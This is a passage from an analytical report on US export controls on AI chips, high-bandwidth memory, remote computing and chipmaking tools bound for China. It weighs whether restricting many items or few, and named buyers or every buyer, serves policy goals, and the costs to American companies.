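TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, which matters most in training. A chip running a finished model often spends more time fetching data than calculating, because it has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word or part of a word.

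A chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, must read 70 gigabytes from memory for each step. The H100's memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough for about 48 steps a second for a single user, while the H20's delivers 4,000, enough for about 57. The H20 could therefore answer one user faster than the H100, the chip it was supposed to be a weak substitute for. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the parameters for all of them.

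BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued that December, added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule covers HBM that delivers more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3 delivers 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly seven per square millimetre. The threshold was low enough to cover every kind of HBM then in production, so memory makers could not do what Nvidia had done with chips and design a slightly slower product for China.

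The memory control applied to HBM sold by itself. HBM already attached to a processor followed the rules for the processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China with 96 gigabytes of it. The control was aimed at Chinese processors such as Huawei's Ascend, which need the same memory. BIS restricted the H20 separately in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip there, before the chip became a bargaining item in trade talks.

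### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

Controls on shipments to China did little about chips in Malaysia or the Gulf that Chinese companies might rent or buy through intermediaries. In its last days, the Biden administration tried to address this with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended licence requirements for advanced chips to nearly every country, with exceptions.

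According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, one exception let companies export the chips to 18 allies and partners, and another let them export small amounts of computing power anywhere except countries under an arms embargo. The limit was 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. Most other countries had a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved data-centre operators could build beyond it.

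The same rule controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without relying on the company that made it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training at that scale would take about 32,000 H100s three months, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

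BIS exempted models whose developers had already published the weights, since a licence cannot stop people downloading a public file. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. This was sensible, but it let a foreign developer weaken the American control by publishing the weights of a strong model.

The number of training operations is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, and performed close to leading American models of the time. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. This requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with its models.

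After protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The administration promised a replacement but took eighteen months to issue one, and in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

### Renting chips abroad

The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the listing of model weights. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Unusually, BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

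Before this, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could pay a data centre in another country to use one. The chip never entered China, so the controls on shipments to China did not obviously apply. The controls' legal reach is still disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

A data centre may supply up to 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies without a licence. That equals about 758 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have a TPP of 15,832 each, or about 95 standard eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so the limit is 333 of those chips.

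That is small compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more now used to train a leading model, but it is still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200. On 758 of them, the run would have taken about five months instead of two.

BIS anticipated some ways of avoiding the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its chips among several linked buildings. The licence requirement also applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later starts renting them to Chinese customers. A reseller also cannot avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual de minimis allowance does not apply. Data centres that were already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

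The rule has other gaps. BIS adds up what a data centre supplies to all its Chinese customers, but not what one Chinese customer rents from unconnected data centres. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten operators. It would struggle to train one large model across all ten, but it could run finished models, test ideas or generate training data. The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to reach a US data centre that buys its chips domestically and rents them to a Chinese company.

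The licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and the three other added countries is a cruder safeguard. It lets officials question shipments before the chips leave, but honest buyers there must also apply and wait. The exempt American-headquartered companies must still follow the limit on renting to Chinese customers, and exporters must still report chips shipped to these companies.

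### What Nvidia and AMD may sell to China

While BIS was working on remote access, it relaxed the control on direct sales. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X barely does, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000. The B200 and the rest of Nvidia's Blackwell generation exceed the limits, so applications for them face a presumption of denial.

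The upper limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which BIS started in 2022. But the exporter must meet several conditions that the earlier rules lacked:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS issued the rule.
- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
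- The Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment.

The first and third conditions make it pointless to design another H20. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its cap, which is half of those sales, would be zero. The conditions do much less to limit total exports of a popular chip. If American customers had received a million H200s, the cap would allow 500,000 to go to China, with a combined TPP of almost eight billion.

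The policy does not extend to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so "corporate structure alone can disqualify" an application from case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for Singapore, which is odd if officials mainly want to keep computing power out of China. The exclusion could be justified if foreign subsidiaries are harder to monitor, but it is not obvious that American officials can inspect a data centre more easily in Shanghai than in Singapore.

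Few chips have moved under the policy so far. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, because the chips also needed Beijing's permission. Each company reportedly had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The full allowance is more than 130 times the threshold in the November rule, which triggers a licence requirement rather than a ban. American officials have evidently been willing to license amounts far above that threshold.

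Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported in November, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, although it can still legally sell the H200 there with a licence.

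### The bills in Congress

BIS could relax the limits on Blackwell chips as easily as it relaxed those on the H200, but Congress is close to removing that option for a time. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools. The bill was not yet law, but lawmakers expected to pass it within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so measures attached to one are unusually likely to become law.

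The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Before licensing a sale of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that it would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access, according to a July summary from Senator Jim Banks' office (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Officials could no longer approve exports in bulk.

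The version Banks introduced in April went further, according to *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA. It set the ban at a TPP of 21,000, the same limit as the January rule, but also banned some chips first sold after 1 January 2026 with a TPP as low as 4,800. This would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the upper limit. The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones, even for chips like the H200, until officials sent Congress a national AI strategy. Congress may have changed these provisions before adding the Act to the defence bill.

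The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. As introduced in 2025, it would require restricted chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. One way to verify location is to time a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China.

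The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, shows why lawmakers want such checks. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China, which the company denies. Location checks would help detect a chip that a smuggler had moved to Shanghai, but not a Chinese company renting one that had stayed in Singapore. The two controls cover different routes, so neither can replace the other.

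### Comparing the four targets

| Target | China's dependence | Ease of copying | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High, because Chinese factories cannot meet demand | Very hard without advanced factories | Moderate: few makers, but small and easy to resell |
| High-bandwidth memory | High, but falling as CXMT improves | Hard, especially at good yields | Moderate: three main makers, but stockpiles and unofficial sales |
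| Remote computing | Moderate, as a substitute for scarce chips at home | Customers cannot copy the service but can keep models they train | Good with large providers, weaker with small ones and shell companies |
| AI models | Lower, because China has strong models of its own | Very easy once the weights leak | Depends on developers' security and customer checks |

Of the options, chips and memory are what China depends on most and would find hardest to copy. But sellers lose control of them on delivery, as the makers of SMIC's machines did. Restricting memory as well as chips is useful because Huawei cannot build good AI processors without it, but CXMT's progress in making memory means that this control would be less durable than the one on chips.

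Rented computing works more like the software licences that Huawei lost, because the provider can cut the customer off at any time. This is an argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips rather than buy them. Washington would keep some leverage, providers would earn the revenue, and officials could require them to report large customers. The objection is that a customer can train a model in a few months and then download it. Cutting off access would stop the customer from training another model there, but it would still have the one it downloaded. A provider also may not know what a customer is training.

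A sensible policy would therefore be stricter about large training runs than about everyday use. The November rule does this only roughly, because it is based on the number of chips rather than what customers do with them. It could still be a reasonable compromise, since a provider can count chips without looking at its customers' data.

A general export control would be least effective on models. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A single theft would permanently defeat the control, whereas smugglers have to move chips shipment by shipment. China also has its own models, many of them free to download, so most users denied an American one would lose only a modest amount of quality.

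Restricting a model is easier to justify when it has a dangerous ability that no published model has, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software. A few months' delay could then give defenders time to fix the flaws. Officials would have to test for that ability directly, because the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of it. The developer's own security would also matter more than licensing, because a licence requirement does not prevent theft.

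### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The clearest effect of chip controls is on computing power. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips in 2024, while ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips, including H20s. If all of Microsoft's chips were H100s and all of ByteDance's were H20s, their total processing performance (TPP) would be about 7.7 billion and 545 million, respectively. Microsoft would have bought about twice as many chips as ByteDance ordered, but with fourteen times the computing power. The real ratio was probably smaller, because some Chinese orders may have been for better chips, but chip counts alone can still understate the gap.

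The research group Epoch AI found a similar imbalance between countries in its 2025 data on large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the data and China about 15 per cent. The data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide theirs. American companies also had more money to spend, so the controls explain only part of the difference.

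Domestic production has not closed the gap. If SMIC got 900,000 working Ascend chips from 100,000 wafers, Huawei could pair them into 450,000 Ascend 910C processors. Each has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,000, so together they would equal about 340,000 H200s by that measure. That would be a substantial supply for China, but less than Microsoft bought in 2024, and the 910C has slower memory than the H200.

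The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and late in the year the lag was still measured in months. Even a large disadvantage in computing power can produce a short lag when the whole field is moving quickly, so the short lag that critics cite does not necessarily mean the controls have failed.

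If leading developers use four times as much computing power each year and also become three times as efficient with it, their effective computing power grows twelvefold a year. A country with a tenth as much effective computing power, growing at the same rate, would take about eleven months (ln 10 ÷ ln 12 years) to reach the leader's current level. With a quarter as much, it would lag by about seven months.

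The calculation leaves out distillation and the spread of published methods, which shorten the lag, so the true disadvantage could be larger. It also assumes that China's supply keeps pace. If China's computing power stopped growing while everyone became more efficient, the lag would lengthen every year. The growth of China's supply may therefore matter more than its present size, which makes the decision on hundreds of thousands of H200s more important than one on a few crates of smuggled chips.

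DeepSeek is the usual example of efficient training defeating the controls, but it used chips that the 2022 rule did not cover. The final training run for its V3 model cost an estimated $5.6 million, far less than many people thought a model of that quality required, though this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies, which have far more chips, could use them too.

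Efficiency gains are a more serious problem if the aim is to deny China a particular capability than if it is to stay ahead. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that needed 2,048 H800s in late 2024 would need about 230 in late 2026. That is less than a third of what a Chinese company may now rent from a single data centre without triggering the licence requirement. BIS could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would eventually be regulating ordinary business computing.

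## Is it better to restrict a few items or many?

A government can broaden its export controls by restricting more kinds of items or by restricting the same items for more buyers. The evidence on these differs, though debates about broad and narrow controls often treat them as one choice. Restricting items that other countries also make tends to cost American companies sales without depriving China of much. Restricting more buyers closes gaps that Chinese companies have used, but it only helps if China cannot get the item elsewhere.

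All four combinations exist:

| | Named buyers | Every buyer in the country |
|---|---|---|
| **Few items** | SMIC's 2020 listing, strict only for equipment unique to chips at 10 nanometres or below | EUV lithography machines, which no company in China can buy |
| **Many items** | Huawei's listing, which covers nearly everything under US rules | The US embargo on Cuba |

### The case for a small yard

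In late 2022 Jake Sullivan described the Biden administration's policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence". The policy would restrict a few technologies of real military importance very strictly and leave ordinary trade alone. A Commerce Department official called it a "scalpel approach".

Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* agrees that a short list has practical advantages. Every added item brings more licence applications for officials to decide and more shipments to check. Companies and allied governments also cooperate more readily when the rules affect little of their trade. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. In the 1970s they asked for thousands of exceptions each year. Under one exception, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines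 for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its partners did too. The length of the list was only part of the problem, because détente had also made every government keener to trade.

Supporters of a small yard also want American companies to keep the revenue that pays for research. Chip companies have enormous fixed costs, which each additional sale spreads more thinly. According to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, American chip companies spent nearly $50 billion on plant and equipment in 2022. China bought 31.4 per cent of the world's chips that year, and American companies supplied 53.4 per cent of those, so American chips sold in China made up about a sixth of the world market. In the worst case, a company that lost its Chinese sales would cut its research, fall behind and lose customers elsewhere.

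### What a short list leaves on sale

Restricting a few items works only if no unrestricted item can do the same job. The ban on EUV machines left immersion DUV machines on sale, and SMIC used those to make 7-nanometre chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how ASML legally shipped such machines to China, where factories then had them upgraded. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue.

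Less specialised tools create a similar problem. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a November 2024 CSIS study by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, explains that one kind of etching machine can serve several generations of chip. A buyer can promise to use it for older chips and then install it on an advanced line, often without the seller finding out.

In his November 2025 testimony, McGuire argued that the United States should restrict important chipmaking tools for every buyer in China, because lists of named companies cannot keep up. Of the four largest Chinese chipmakers by his count, SMIC, YMTC and Huawei were on the Entity List and CXMT was not. Even the listed companies had plants that were not listed:

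- Several chip plants linked to Huawei were unlisted, and some stood across the street from listed ones.
- SMIC had new plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. It described them publicly as 28-nanometre plants, but McGuire saw evidence that they were working on much finer chips.
- GTX Semiconductor was, in McGuire's account, a front that a listed research centre had created to get around its own listing.

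BIS also applied a more lenient licensing policy to some listed subsidiaries than to their parents. Once a tool reaches any of these plants, its owner can move it or its parts to another plant, and American officials are unlikely to see this happen.

McGuire cited a congressional investigation of five Chinese chip plants now under comprehensive US controls. All five were among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Some of those purchases may have come before BIS restricted the buyer, which would also support McGuire's point about delay.

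A countrywide control is simpler to apply because the exporter only needs to know what the machine is and that it is going to China, and doesn't have to work out who owns the factory or what it will make. McGuire proposed two such controls. One would cover tools, including all DUV lithography machines, that BIS already considers chokepoints but restricts only for certain plants. The other would cover every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced factories use.

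Wafer size is a convenient dividing line because a buyer can lie about its plans more easily than about a machine's dimensions. But most factories making chips at 90 nanometres or below use 300-millimetre tools, so this control would also affect the makers of chips for cars and washing machines. McGuire considers that an advantage. China made 34 per cent of the world's older types of chips in 2023, and he cites a forecast that it will make 47 per cent by 2027.

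Slowing that growth is a different aim from keeping AI chips out of China's reach. It might prevent Western manufacturers from becoming dependent on Chinese chips, but the control would have to cover a lot of ordinary commerce. The control on lithography tools would mainly extend restrictions to more buyers, while the one on 300-millimetre tools would also restrict many more items and serve a new purpose.

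### Why lists grow

A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that "every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard", meaning the set of items under control. The Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies all wanted to control more items. The same pressure made CoCom's lists grow, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives three reasons for it.

Civilian industry and military power are hard to separate. CoCom was supposed to restrict only military technology, but after the Korean War began and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials wanted to weaken the Soviet "war economy" as a whole. Today they point to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages the armed forces and civilian companies to share research and resources. This reasoning could justify restrictions on nearly any profitable industry, because profitable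 industries help a country pay for weapons. Congressman Blaine Luetkemeyer blamed the trade deficit for helping China build up its military and wanted to stop "everything going to China".

In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay from early 2026, Triolo objects that all armed forces use civilian technology and that China's policy of military-civil fusion is vague. This shows that military-civil fusion is a poor guide to what to restrict, since it applies to almost everything, but it doesn't show that any particular sale is safe.

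Governments also use export controls to respond to events. A 1979 law let the president restrict exports for foreign-policy reasons, and Presidents Carter and Reagan used it in response to the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Companies complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it impossible to plan. In 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the US government put six Chinese aerospace companies on the Entity List. It has listed others for helping to watch and repress the Uyghurs or for supplying Russia's war in Ukraine. These listings may be justified, but they do little to preserve a lead in chips, and exporters must check every new name.

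Domestic politics adds to the pressure to restrict more. During the Cold War, members of Congress publicised the discovery that Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory with Western equipment. Under Biden, Republicans accused the administration of being soft on China, and Marco Rubio, then a senator, called its limits on investment there "almost laughable". Officials who approve a sale that later helps an enemy may have to explain it to Congress, but they will probably never hear again about a harmless sale they blocked.

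A fourth reason, especially important for chips, is that officials extend a rule when companies find a way around it. When BIS tightened its limits on AI chips in October 2023, it also extended licence requirements to 43 more countries. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking tool. The November 2026 rule on remote computing added five countries. According to Morrison Foerster, it also left chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is unrestricted. Extending a rule to close a workaround is easier to defend than listing companies over a balloon, because a control achieves little while a close substitute remains on sale.

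A list can also come to cover more products without anyone changing it. The October 2022 rule classed logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below as advanced, but as Triolo points out, the leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometre chips by then. If the threshold stays fixed, it covers more ordinary products every year.

Controls on named buyers have grown quickly through the Entity List. By CSIS's count, BIS added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. It listed many of these companies for helping Russia get around sanctions, so the increase doesn't reflect chip policy alone.

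The list of restricted items can stop growing, at least for a while. CSIS reports that after the trade truce of October 2025, Washington effectively paused new export controls that might affect China. It did so to protect the truce, not because it had decided the list was long enough.

### Companies that listed companies own

Until September 2025, an Entity List entry covered a company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore create a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS found out and listed that one too. BIS said in the Federal Register (2025) that it had spent "substantial efforts" on this and had frequently published new rules just to add affiliates.

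The Affiliates Rule, in force from 29 September 2025, was BIS's attempt to avoid having to list affiliates one by one. Under a test borrowed from the Treasury's sanctions, any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies automatically faces Entity List restrictions. The rule adds stakes together, so it covers a firm in which three listed companies each hold 20 per cent. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

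The rule restricted no new kinds of items, but The Wire China reported that it extended the list to more than 20,000 additional companies, over 75 times as many as BIS had added in all of 2024.

The rule moved much of the work from BIS to exporters. An exporter could previously look up a customer's name on a government list, but now it had to find out who owned the customer, and BIS could hold it liable even for an honest mistake. If it could not establish the ownership, it had to resolve the doubt, find a licence exception or apply for a licence. BIS acknowledged that this would take more time, especially when a company's ownership was not public, but argued that exporters should already have been making the same checks to comply with Treasury sanctions.

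A listed owner can avoid the 50 per cent threshold by reducing its stake to 49 per cent. BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign and investigate further, but such a stake does not trigger the restrictions by itself. The rule also does not cover a front company with no formal ownership link to the firm it serves, or CXMT's subsidiaries while CXMT itself is unlisted.

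The rule lasted six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year under the truce, in which Beijing suspended its own new rules on rare earths. BIS has since extended the suspension by only two months, so unless it acts again, the rule will take effect again on 10 January 2027. For now the old test applies, and a legally separate subsidiary can buy until BIS names it. Exporters have to decide whether to keep paying for ownership checks they may need again within weeks.

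### What controls cost American companies

The best-known estimate of the cost to American business comes from a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Crosignani and three co-authors examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profitability, bank borrowing and employment also fell.

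The $130 billion is a loss in share value, so it reflects investors' expectations rather than sales already lost. An index of large American chip companies fell by 8 per cent after the October 2022 rule but later recovered. According to CSIS, the study also found that the affected companies kept their capital spending stable.

The study also found that after BIS restricted some Chinese customers, American suppliers became more likely to drop others that it had not restricted. They did not make up for this with new customers at home or in allied countries. Non-American companies selling to the restricted Chinese firms, by contrast, earned more. A list of named buyers can therefore also reduce American sales to companies that are not on it, while the listed companies buy from non-American suppliers. In a later version of the study, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues still conclude that the controls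 impose significant costs on the firms whose technology they are supposed to protect.

Part of the reason is that the rules are hard to follow. One public commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the October 2022 rule, and that other companies would either not know whether they were following it or "over-comply" by refusing legitimate sales. A clear countrywide ban on a few machines might cause less confusion and over-compliance than a long list of restricted buyers, since sellers could be sure that everything else was legal.

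Other studies find much less harm. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, 2024) uses the accounts of the three largest American toolmakers to show that their revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, although the 2024 figure was an estimate. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found no effect on innovation at American chip companies. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* describes the loss of revenue as small for chipmakers and larger for toolmakers, and predicts that it will increase as the rules cover more chips.

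These results can both be true. Chinese factories were expanding quickly and stockpiling tools before the next round of controls, so American toolmakers could sell more than before and still sell less than they would have without controls. Several companies told Reinsch and colleagues that this was happening. Stockpiling also brings sales forward rather than adding to them. In 2024 the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, expected Chinese orders to fall because customers were struggling to absorb what they had already bought.

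Suppliers can also sometimes make up lost Chinese sales elsewhere. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts demand from the number of wafers the world needs, wherever factories make them. If China cannot buy an advanced tool, a factory in Taiwan or Arizona may buy it instead. A supplier is more likely to find another buyer for an advanced tool in short supply than for an ordinary one bought mainly by Chinese factories.

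Allen did find a clear effect on where American companies make their tools. In 2016 the three toolmakers' sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of all chipmaking tools shipped there from the United States. The ratio was 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024. American companies had moved production for China to places such as Singapore and Malaysia, at first partly because some controls applied only to goods leaving the United States. This probably hurt American factory workers more than shareholders, who may have lost little.

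This shift makes trade statistics hard to interpret. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, studied monthly trade data for the European Commission. After Washington imposed controls without its allies, American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. They conclude that such controls may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them. That seems right for Europe and Japan, which have large toolmakers. But some of Singapore's gain may have gone to American companies, since KLA and Applied Materials both have factories there.

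The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, modelled a complete separation of the American and Chinese chip markets and estimated that American chip sales would fall by about $77 billion in the first year (ITIF, 2025). No current control comes close to complete separation, so the estimate is useful mainly as a warning against adding items without limit.

### Designing out American parts

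Companies can stop buying American products before a ban forces them to. An investor in YMTC told the Financial Times in 2024 that the chipmaker uses Chinese equipment if it can, then looks for a supplier in any country except the United States, and if there isn't one, develops the tool with a supplier. Reinsch and colleagues found signs that American companies were losing business this way in deposition, etching, inspection and testing.

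Foreign toolmakers were also removing American parts from their machines. One Japanese company reportedly did this and advertised its products as beyond the reach of US rules. CSIS's Allen heard that some Chinese customers required their suppliers to keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

It is hard to say how much business this has cost. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed people in the industry, and the study by Reinsch and colleagues was paid for by Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American equipment companies that would gain from looser controls. Reinsch and colleagues report that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 21 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2023. Allen puts the 2023 share at 9.6 per cent, and another industry estimate is about 15 per cent. The share probably did rise, but 40 per cent looks too high, because China's own industry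 association reported only 35 per cent for 2025.

The December 2024 rule covers foreign tools that contain even one chip made using American technology. McGuire thinks that removing American parts barely helps toolmakers avoid the rule, because every modern tool has such a chip. But the rule exempts 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Toolmakers there can still gain by replacing American parts, and they are best placed to take American companies' customers.

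Allen argues that half measures bring few of the benefits of an aggressive policy but nearly all its drawbacks, because buyers already worry about what Washington will do next. If buyers will look for alternatives however short the list is, keeping it short saves less American business than supporters of a small yard hope. The argument is strongest for machines already close to the limits. It is weaker for products such as vacuum pumps, where buyers' fears probably do depend on whether Washington has started restricting pumps.

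### What controls cost the government

Longer lists also use up officials' time. The March 2026 CSIS survey found that 33 per cent of companies had waited more than 300 days for a licence decision. Of the companies that had lost business through delays, 58 per cent had apparently lost customers to foreign competitors and 42 per cent had more than $10 million of exports held up. The survey doesn't separate the effect of longer lists from the effects of understaffing or caution during the trade talks.

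McGuire wants Congress to give BIS more money for enforcement, more technical experts, greater freedom in hiring, better data analysis and wider access to classified computer systems. Without that help, each additional restricted item leaves officials less time for the rest. Triolo would instead give BIS less to do. For example, it could stop pursuing smugglers of older chips such as the A100 and concentrate on the newest.

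Restricting more items nearly always adds work, because somebody has to write a technical definition for each one, answer exporters' questions about it and revise it as the industry changes. A control that covers more buyers does not necessarily add work. If BIS refuses a machine to everyone in China, it can reject most applications without studying the customer. If it restricts only named buyers, it has to keep finding new subsidiaries, as it did before the Affiliates Rule.

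### Triolo's sliding scale

Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China, would rather restrict fewer items. He complains that officials did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rule, and wants a standing panel of industry experts to help them review thresholds regularly. Restrictions on chipmaking would start at 3 or 2 nanometres, and those on AI chips would start at Nvidia's Rubin generation or at Feynman, which the company plans for 2028. Blackwell chips, which Congress is close to banning, would be legal to sell. Triolo would also lift all the controls on memory.

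Regular reviews are a good idea whether one favors strict or loose controls, because a threshold that nobody revisits will eventually cover the wrong products. An industry panel would know the technology well, but many of its members would have a commercial interest in what is restricted.

The proposed thresholds are harder to defend if the aim is to slow Chinese AI. Triolo argues that keeping the 14-nanometre limit makes little sense because Chinese chipmakers have already passed it. But a control that fails to stop a country from making a chip can still limit how many it makes. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips, though not nearly enough to meet demand. A 3-nanometre threshold would let it buy much of the equipment it needs to expand.

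Triolo's case against memory controls is stronger for flash than for DRAM. YMTC makes flash memory, which stores files in phones and computers, and BIS listed it partly because it might supply Huawei. Triolo finds that reasoning circular because nobody had shown that Huawei's phones threatened national security. The world is also short of memory, so holding back Chinese production raises prices for everyone. But CXMT makes DRAM, which manufacturers stack to produce HBM. Lifting the controls on DRAM equipment would help China ease one of the main shortages holding back its AI chips.

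### More items or more buyers?

The answer depends heavily on the item, as McGuire's two proposals show. Extending the control on DUV lithography to all of China would cost American toolmakers little directly, because no American company makes these machines. The Dutch company ASML would bear most of the cost, so the Dutch government would have to agree or give in to pressure. Chinese buyers could not buy comparable machines elsewhere in any quantity. Even Reinsch and colleagues, in their toolmaker-funded study, accept strict controls on specialised tools for advanced chips when China cannot buy the tools elsewhere or develop them quickly. Their main example is EUV lithography, and immersion DUV machines come close to meeting the same conditions.

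Restricting every 300-millimetre tool would be a much worse trade-off. The three big American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, and China provides about 40 per cent of revenue at every major equipment company. Much of that equipment is for etching and deposition, and Chinese companies already supply over 40 per cent of what China buys in those categories. If Japan did not join the ban, Tokyo Electron could take much of the remaining sales. The ban would slow the growth of Chinese chipmaking for a time, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue.

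Even the better of the two proposals would need exceptions. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory in China for the world market, and in January 2026 American officials had to arrange new temporary permission for their Chinese plants to receive equipment. Makers of car chips would ask for similar treatment. BIS would then still have to keep a list of buyers, but it would list the companies allowed to buy. A new Chinese subsidiary would need permission before it could buy, whereas today it can buy freely until BIS notices it.

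## Does restricting an item speed up its replacement?

Restricting an item probably speeds up its replacement when Chinese companies already make an inferior version and mainly lack customers for it. A ban speeds up replacement much less when no Chinese company can make the item. China was already trying to replace most of what Washington has restricted, so a ban is more likely to change when China's dependence ends than whether it ends. How much the timing matters depends on when the United States expects to need the leverage.

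### Captive customers

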